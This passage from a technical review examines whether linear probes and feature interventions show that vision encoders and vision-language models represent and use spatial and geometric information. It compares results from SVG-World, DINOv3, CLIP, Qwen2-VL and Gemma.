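Here E is the average over images, f̄ is the average of the features, and W and μ have their best-fitting values. Suppose 12 of an encoder's 768 features contain 12 positions exactly, and the other 756 vary just as much for unrelated reasons. An ordinary probe gets an R² of 1, but reverse predictivity is only 12/768, or about 1.6%.

Twelve quantities can account for variation in at most 12 directions, so reverse predictivity cannot exceed the share of the total variation that lies in the 12 directions where the features vary most. Dividing reverse predictivity by this ceiling makes encoders easier to compare.

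Spectral concentration measures how much of the variation in those same leading directions is linear in z, after rescaling them to vary equally. A high score means the chosen quantities linearly account for most of the variation in the features' leading directions.

Transfer across conditions trains a probe on one kind of picture and tests it on another with the same underlying quantities.

The researchers checked the tests on small networks whose inputs were 256 random waves computed from two numbers. With 1,024 features, a linear readout recovered both numbers almost perfectly, whether or not the network had been trained. Reverse predictivity was about 0.2 in the untrained network and 0.78 after training to report the numbers. It rose to 0.99 when training also penalised large weights. Reading a number from features that barely vary with it takes large weights, so the penalty favours features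 that vary strongly with the number.

All three tests can therefore detect differences that an ordinary probe misses. But a low score rules out only a linear world model of the chosen quantities. In the example with 768 features, reverse predictivity is close to zero even though the positions have perfectly straight axes at right angles. An encoder that represents an angle as a circle would also score badly if z contained the angle instead of its sine and cosine.

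### SVG-World

Kutluozen and colleagues applied the tests to SVG-World, a set of computer-drawn scenes, each with four people and two animals. The same program draws each layout in two styles, an underwater world and a Western, with 10,000 pictures of each. The probes predicted the horizontal position and depth of the six figures, 12 numbers in total.

In DINOv3, using the average of all patch tokens, the correlation between predicted and true positions was as follows:

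| Encoder | Same style | Other style |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Untrained | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The trained encoder's lead was almost the same in both columns, 0.40 and 0.42. It was largest for the animals, which are small. For them, the correlation across styles averaged about 0.76 in the trained encoder and was around zero or negative in the untrained one. The researchers call the stability of directions across styles the "strongest signal" of learned structure among their tests, because there is no obvious reason why random features would produce it.

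By contrast, DINOv3 was far from a linear world model. For the class token in the underwater scenes, reverse predictivity was 0.21, about a third of its ceiling of 0.61. An untrained copy scored about a twentieth of its own ceiling.

#### When the scale does not transfer

Despite the correlations across styles, the transferred probes predicted positions inaccurately. Without any adjustment, their R² was −58.8, which means that the typical error was almost eight times the standard deviation of the positions. The features have different scales in the two styles, so a probe trained on one produces predictions that are much too spread out in the other. Correlation doesn't reflect this error because it ignores scale and measures only whether the predictions rise and fall with the true values.

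This failure is similar to a misplaced threshold, but for numerical predictions. The researchers had already subtracted each style's average features, so a simple offset cannot explain it. When they rescaled the probe's output using half the target pictures, R² rose to 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for untrained encoders. The shared directions are real, but they explain less than a third of the variation in position in the new style.

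#### Untrained CLIP

DINOv3 is also a favourable case. The next table compares several encoders with untrained copies of themselves, with the trained value first in each cell.

| Encoder | R² of ordinary probe | Share of reverse-predictivity ceiling | Correlation across styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
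| DeiT (supervised) | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

These values come from probes trained on a single summary of each image, such as the class token. The researchers tuned the penalty on large weights for each probe. With a fixed penalty, the untrained DINOv3 had an R² of 0.33 instead of 0.66, because untrained features vary much less and a probe needs larger weights to read them. A badly chosen penalty can therefore lower the untrained control's score and make training look more important than it was.

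With CLIP, whose encoder Abdullaeva and colleagues used in the geometry experiments, probes transferred almost as well in an untrained copy as in the trained one. With ResNet-50, they transferred considerably better in the untrained copy, though that copy is an imperfect control because its normalisation steps had not adapted to the pictures. Both styles draw the figures in the same places, so probes might transfer fairly well in an encoder that only preserves a picture's layout. The same could be true of two geometry tasks with similar diagrams. A transferred CLIP probe is therefore good evidence of learned structure only if the same probe fails on an untrained copy.

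Reverse predictivity scores should also be compared with those of raw pixels. On SVG-World, raw pixels reach 42% of their ceiling, more than the class token of DINOv3. The pictures in 3D Shapes each show one object in a plain room. On that set, raw pixels scored 0.84, the untrained DINOv3 0.67 and the trained one 0.11. Position, size and colour cause most of the variation in such simple pictures, so an encoder that changes its input little will score well.

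Low reverse predictivity isn't necessarily a defect either, because an encoder meant for many purposes should represent much more than the positions of six figures. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model in the study, the R² of ordinary probes rose from 0.86 to 0.91, while reverse predictivity fell from 0.26 to 0.17. The larger models represented positions more accurately, but positions accounted for a smaller share of the variation in their representations.

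Scenes with several objects are harder still. In an earlier set of drawings, two faces could appear anywhere, and the probe had to predict the features of the left and right face separately. R² stayed below about 0.45 for every property, even with the trained encoder, although most properties were easy to read when there was only one face. Geometry tasks also require matching properties to objects. To judge whether AB is parallel to CD, an encoder has to match each line's direction to the right pair of points.

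### Equal accuracy in dissimilar encoders

Structure may also be shared across encoders, not only across tasks. Using photographs of hands, Shkolnikov (2026) tested whether encoders that support equally accurate probes for a geometric quantity also represent geometry in the same way. Linear probes predicted how far each of the five fingers was bent, with 6,400 photographs for training and 1,600 for testing.

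Five encoders had nearly the same accuracy, with R² between 0.547 and 0.559. They included CLIP and SigLIP 2, which were trained on images with text, and DINOv3, which was trained on images alone. Shkolnikov then compared the encoders' features using CKA, which measures how similarly two encoders arrange the same images. CKA is 1 if the arrangements are identical except for rotation and overall scale, and 0 if they are unrelated.

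| Pair of encoders | CKA | Difference in R² |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 and CLIP | 0.41 | 0.008 |
| DINOv2 and DINOv3 | 0.88 | 0.033 |

Across all 28 pairs of eight encoders, the correlation between similarity and the difference in accuracy was 0.03. With so few pairs, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. But the least similar pair had almost the same accuracy, with a smaller difference than the most similar pair, which shows that equal accuracy does not require similar features.

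Shkolnikov suggests a simple explanation. The probes reduce 1,024 features to five angles, and many ways of doing that work equally well. CKA also depends most on the directions in which the features vary most, and finger angles may account for little of that variation. If so, two encoders could have a high or low CKA whether or not they represent the fingers similarly.

Each encoder in this study had its own newly trained probe, so the equal scores show that finger angles are about equally readable in the five encoders. Only a transfer test within one encoder could show whether it uses the same direction for the bend of a finger and, say, the angle between two drawn lines.

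## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe's success means that a weighted sum of the features predicts the answer. The probe's training doesn't take into account the weights of the model's later layers. Those layers may use the same information along a different direction, or not use it at all. Even if a probe transferred perfectly between all eight geometry tasks, its direction might have no influence on a vision-language model's answers.

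Researchers test for such influence with interventions, in which they change the features partway through a run, let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the answer changes. Lepori and colleagues did this by adding a "different" direction to the features of a "same" pair. Two studies from 2026 do it for the positions of objects in photographs, and one also transfers probes between datasets.

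### Accuracy and effect

Suppose a model answers a yes/no question, and let ℓ be the amount by which its score for "yes" exceeds its score for "no". For small changes in the features, the remaining layers behave roughly like a linear readout with some weight vector r. If an experimenter adds β times the probe's weight vector w to the features, then

change in ℓ ≈ β (r·w)

The probe's accuracy on a target task does not depend on r. For instance, suppose the concept moves two features equally, so its direction is u = (2, 2), but the model reads only the first, so r = (1, 0):

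| Probe weights | Threshold | Accuracy | Change in ℓ for β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | Well placed | 100% | 0 |
| (1, 0) | Too high | 50% | 2 |

In an intervention, a larger strength β can also make up for poor alignment. In the worked example for the error formula, a probe with an alignment of 0.1 was right only 58% of the time. But if r points along u, a push ten times as strong along that probe's direction changes ℓ as much as a push along u itself, unless the side effects disrupt the model's answer first.

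Any large enough change to the features will alter some answers, and on a two-way question some of the altered answers will be correct. Experimenters therefore repeat the intervention with random directions. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to the tested direction r, so its effect mostly measures general disruption. Directions from probes trained on shuffled labels would be a stricter baseline.

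### Swapping strips of an image

Cui and colleagues studied five vision-language models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. Their simplest pictures show three coloured squares in a row or column, and the model has to name, for example, the colour of the square to the left of the middle one. Linear probes trained on the squares' tokens decoded the order of the squares almost perfectly from the encoder's output. The same probes worked on the empty background above and below each square, so the information about order extended over whole strips of the picture.

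To test whether the language model uses this information, they swapped the features of the left and right strips with those from a second picture, chosen so that the colours stayed in place and only the order information changed. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the answer switched to the square on the opposite side. Swapping only the squares' own tokens did not reliably change the answer.

The squares' tokens can still matter. When Cui and colleagues removed the information about order from the encoder's output, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the squares fell from 100% to 60%, still well above the 33% expected from guessing. In this condition, exchanging the squares' tokens in the middle layers of the language model did switch the answer. The language model had apparently worked out the order itself. An intervention can therefore fail because the model has another copy of the information.

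Gemma 3 4B is a better example of information that probes can read but that showed no effect on the model's answers. Probes read vertical order from its encoder about as well as horizontal order, but swapping strips at the encoder's output did not change its answers about columns of squares. Cui and colleagues take this to mean that ordering information is missing, which is hard to reconcile with their own probe results. More likely, the language model doesn't use the information in that form, at least for these pictures.

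They also found a case in which the failure of probes to transfer reveals little about whether the model uses the information. They trained probes on rows of squares shifted to the left and tested them on rows shifted to the right. In Gemma, test accuracy was 10% or less at every layer examined, although guessing would give 33%. The probes had learned where each square was in the picture rather than its place in the row. A probe trained on both layouts got nearly everything right. In horizontal rows, exchanging strips between the layouts shifted the answers partly according to absolute position and partly according to order, so the model was using information that a probe trained on one layout would have missed.

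### Amplifying position in photographs

Exchanging features requires pairs of pictures that differ in only one respect, which is impractical with ordinary photographs, so for these Cui and colleagues multiplied the probes' weight vectors by a strength β and added them to every image token. They tested the models with questions about pairs of objects in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the two options, and counted it as correct only if the model was right both times.

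The correction rate of up to 55% comes from Qwen2-VL-2B with the best strength chosen separately for every failure. Random directions corrected 13% under the same rule. The rate is lower when one strength has to serve for all items, and retesting the items that were already correct reveals damage:

| | Qwen2-VL-2B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures corrected, best strength for each item | 54.5% | 40.2% |
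| Failures corrected, best single strength | 42.6% | 26.8% |
| Failures corrected at β = 6, all items retested | 36.9% | 22.6% |
| Correct answers spoiled at β = 6 | 6.4% | 18.5% |
| Overall accuracy, before and after | 60.0% → 70.9% | 52.7% → 53.6% |

For Gemma, the gains and losses almost cancel out. This may be because the intervention adds the same vectors to every token of every picture, so the vectors carry no information about which object is on the left. They may make the model more sensitive to the layout, as Cui and colleagues believe, or they may push it towards one of the two answers. A push towards "right" would correct many failures where the correct answer is "right" and spoil some of the items where it is "left". In a further test of whether objects were on or under a table, the correct answer was "on" for 53 of Gemma's 55 failures, so a push towards "on" would have been enough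 to correct most of them. Separate correction rates for each answer would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### Moving the probe to another dataset or axis

Cui and colleagues then amplified directions from probes trained elsewhere. They used only Qwen2-VL-2B for this, with COCO and What'sUp, a set of staged photographs of household objects. The horizontal probes distinguish left from right, and the vertical probes distinguish above from below. The last three columns of the table give the share of failures corrected.

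| Source → target | Probe accuracy on target | Random direction | Transferred probe | Probe trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp horizontal → COCO horizontal | 86% | 16% | 48% | 47% |
| COCO horizontal → What'sUp horizontal | 92% | 12% | 32% | 43% |
| COCO horizontal → COCO vertical | 60% | 2% | 33% | 35% |

The comparison gives the random directions an advantage, because their strength could be chosen separately for each failure, while each probe had a single strength for all failures. In a stricter version of the first transfer, Cui and colleagues chose the strength on some of the failures and tested it on the rest. The transferred probe corrected 46.9% of those, and random directions corrected 6.2%. These percentages match 15 and 2 out of 32, for which the 95% Wilson intervals are 31% to 64% and 2% to 20%. The sample is small, but the difference is too large to attribute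 to chance.

In the third row, the horizontal probe is barely better than chance at telling above from below, yet it corrects almost as many vertical failures as a probe trained on that distinction (the percentages fit 18 and 19 out of 54). Transfer accuracy alone would suggest that the two axes have little in common.

Cui and colleagues suggest that both axes share a component that distinguishes the first object from the second, with "left" and "above" as first. This is plausible, because a model that receives image patches row by row gets the left object before the right and the upper before the lower. The shared component could be small, because a large β compensates for weak alignment. A badly placed threshold could also have lowered the accuracy without weakening the intervention. However, the correction rates count only repaired failures, so a push towards one answer might also explain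 some of this result.

In the second row, by contrast, the COCO probe classifies What'sUp objects with 92% accuracy, better than the 89% it reaches on its own test images, but it corrects fewer failures than the What'sUp probe. Gemma's columns of squares are better evidence of accurate readout without a corresponding effect, because the difference here is 12 failures out of 111, which is within the range of chance, and the two probes also differed in their training. One learned from averages over each object and the other from strips, with "middle" as a third class.

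### Spatial IDs in the words of the question

In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) intervened at a later stage, on the words of the question. They ran each model on a photograph and on its mirror image, then replaced some features from one run with those from the other. Replacing the features of the image tokens changed answers about left and right only when done in early layers, while replacing those of the text tokens did so mainly in later layers. Replacing only the features of the words for the two objects, such as "dog" and "cat", had an effect only in a narrow band of middle layers. Information about position therefore seems to move from the image to the object words in those middle layers.

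To isolate this information, Kang and colleagues pasted computer-rendered objects onto random backgrounds at the 16 positions of a 4 by 4 grid. For each position (i, j), they calculated

ID(i, j) = average over objects of [features of the object's word at (i, j) − that word's average over all positions]

The subtraction removes what is specific to the object, such as being a dog, and leaves what depends on its position. The 16 resulting vectors, called spatial IDs, form an approximate grid when projected onto a horizontal and a vertical direction.

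They then took photographs from COCO, added an ID from the wrong side to the features of the object's word and subtracted that ID's mirror counterpart. Across 11 models, this reversed the preference between the correct answer and its opposite in a median of 64.6% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. The high figure for random vectors reflects the size of the intervention, since Kang and colleagues scaled each ID to five times the length of the word's own features. They also reported results for both the IDs and the random vectors at the layers where the IDs worked best, which somewhat favours the IDs.

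Other results make general disruption an unlikely explanation. In Qwen 3B, adding IDs extracted from object words to other object words reversed 81% of answers, but adding vectors extracted from the words "left" and "right" to those words reversed only 19%. When Kang and colleagues added the correct IDs at an early layer of LLaVA, its accuracy on synthetic pictures rose by 13.4 points. Fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model with an extra penalty for inaccurate IDs raised its accuracy on photographs to 91%, compared with 85% for ordinary fine-tuning of the same length.

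#### The same direction in different questions

Kang and colleagues obtained the IDs from objects' positions but also tested them on other spatial questions. When the reference object was on the left, moving the other object's ID to the right made the answer "far" more likely and "near" less likely. When the reference object was on the right, the effect reversed. The model must therefore have combined the changed position with that of the reference object, because a change that only favored the word "far" could not produce this reversal. When the question was whether an object was between two others, moving its ID to a place between them made "yes" more likely.

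These experiments come closest to moving a direction between geometric questions. They also show that a direction can transfer, and causally affect the model's answers, because the model confuses two relations it should distinguish, here height and depth. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, IDs that made "above" more likely also made "front" more likely and "behind" less likely. (Another passage in the paper pairs "above" with "behind", so the sign of the effect is uncertain.) Kang and colleagues suspect biases in training or a shortcoming of the architecture. Transfer accuracy can reflect a similar confusion, as when the perpendicular probe classified parallel lines as perpendicular.

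Horizontal IDs did not change LLaVA's answers about above and below, and vertical IDs did not change its answers about left and right. In Qwen2-VL-2B, however, the horizontal probe corrected vertical failures. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the two experiments used different models and intervened at different stages, and the horizontal and vertical directions were strongly correlated in some of the 11 models. The two axes may share a causally effective direction in some models but not in others.

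### Information that does not reach the answer

Position is a favourable case, because these models use much of what a probe can read about it. In *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling*, Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav (2025) looked for information that a probe can read but the model does not use. They used Bongard problems, in which the model sees six pictures that follow a rule and six that do not, and has to decide whether a thirteenth follows it. In one problem, the rule is that a person is performing a jump on a motorcycle.

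For each puzzle, Vompa and colleagues averaged the encoder's features over each set of six and assigned the thirteenth picture to the set with the more similar average. They call the accuracy of this simple linear classifier the linear separability ceiling. Most of the eight models they tested did not answer significantly better than it. The table gives accuracies, in per cent, on a set of puzzles about open-ended concepts, where people score 91%:

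| Model and prompt | Model's answers | Classifier on encoder features | Classifier on final-layer features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 59 | 84 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, test picture last | 92 | 88 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, test picture first | 55 | 88 | 55 |
| Pixtral 12B, with written reasoning | 84 | 76 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 94 | 87 | 75 |

The encoder's features are equally informative in the two rows for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but the model's answers fall almost to chance when the test picture comes first. Whether the model uses this information to answer therefore depends on the order of the prompt.

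The name "ceiling" is slightly misleading, since models can exceed it in two ways that Vompa and colleagues describe. In Pixtral, the language model makes the picture features easier to separate, so the same classifier improves from 76% to 88% between the encoder and the final layer. In Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the classifier gets worse in the final layer while the answers are very good, which suggests that the model decides nonlinearly, in a way that no weighted sum of the picture features captures.

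A tuning experiment supports this interpretation. Vompa and colleagues appended 100 trainable tokens to the end of Phi-3.5's prompt. Each token can draw only on those before it, so the added tokens could not alter the features of the pictures. The model's accuracy rose from 59% to 94%, while the classifier's accuracy in the final layer barely changed. On another set of puzzles, about people interacting with objects, the same method reached only 63%, below the classifier's 72%. To exceed the classifier's accuracy on these puzzles, the researchers had to adapt the language model's weights, which raised the model's accuracy to 79%.

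They also compared the classifier's successes with the model's, puzzle by puzzle. In 29 of 128 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, the model tended to be right where the classifier on final-layer features was wrong. Some of these cases come from Gemma models whose final-layer classifier scored exactly 50%, a failure that disappeared with newer software. With the encoder's features, the classifier and the model tended to agree in 95 of the 128 combinations. But agreement alone doesn't show that the model uses the classifier's direction, because both may do better on easier puzzles.

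Training Phi-3.5's final features to separate linearly improved the classifier more than the model's answers, and it lowered accuracy on a more general test. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered 92% of the open-ended puzzles correctly, and the classifier got 75% from its final layer. Adding a training objective for linear separation raised the classifier to 94% and the answers to 96%. The same training on the puzzles about people and objects lowered Phi-3.5's accuracy on A-OKVQA, a test of general questions about pictures, from 74% to 56%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 65%.

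The cross-task tests in this study used fine-tuned models. Pixtral, trained on the puzzles about people and objects, improved from 29% to 44% at matching captions to pictures on a different benchmark, and to 55% with the extra objective. Vompa and colleagues did not apply a classifier trained on one task to another, so these gains are evidence of fine-tuning transfer, which can have causes other than a shared direction.

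### Losing track of a line

When a model fails at a visual task, the information may also have been weak from the start. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to follow a line and name the coloured dots along it. As the turns of a spiral moved closer together, people's accuracy fell only from 100% to 98.6%, while GPT-5.4's fell from 95% to 20%, even though the picture had just one line and no crossings. A growing share of its errors were jumps to the neighbouring turn. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.4.

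To look inside a model, Hong and colleagues drew a path with no others nearby, then added one or two. They trained probes on the token of the current dot in Qwen3-VL-8B:

| | No nearby path | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model traces the path correctly | 100% | 98% | 28% |
| Probe reads the current dot's colour | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe reads the next dot's colour, best encoder layer | 57% | 48% | 37% |

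The next dot's colour becomes harder to read in the encoder itself, so the language model failing to use good information can't fully explain the errors. But with one nearby path, the model still traces almost perfectly even though the probe identifies the next dot less than half the time. The model probably finds the next dot by comparing tokens, which the probe cannot do because it only takes a weighted sum of the current dot's features. Hong and colleagues did not intervene on these features, so the weaker information is correlated with the errors but has not been shown to cause them.

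### An intervention across geometric questions

There is good evidence that models use directions for left and right that a linear method can find, and that some of these directions keep their effect on new photographs. Extending this conclusion to geometry is risky because encoders receive position as an input. Gemma's encoder adds learned position numbers to each patch, so a probe can read the order of the squares perfectly from the encoder's first layer, before the tokens have exchanged any information. Encoders receive no such input for parallelism or right angles, which they have to work out by comparing parts of the picture.

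Abdullaeva and colleagues could not test whether a model uses the directions their probes found, because they probed a CLIP encoder with no language model attached to answer questions. None of the intervention studies took a direction learned for one question about lines and angles and applied it to another. Such a test would require a vision-language model that answers both questions better than chance. An experimenter would train a probe for parallel lines on the encoder's features, add the probe's direction to the features of pictures of line pairs, and ask the model whether the lines are perpendicular.

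The model should become more likely to answer "yes" if the direction represents regularity, and less likely if it represents the size of the angle. If the model does not use the direction to judge perpendicularity, the direction should have no more effect than a random one. Asking instead whether the lines meet at an angle other than 90 degrees would rule out the possibility that the direction makes "yes" more likely whatever the question. The experimenter would also have to retest the pictures that the model had already judged correctly, as Gemma's results on photographs show.
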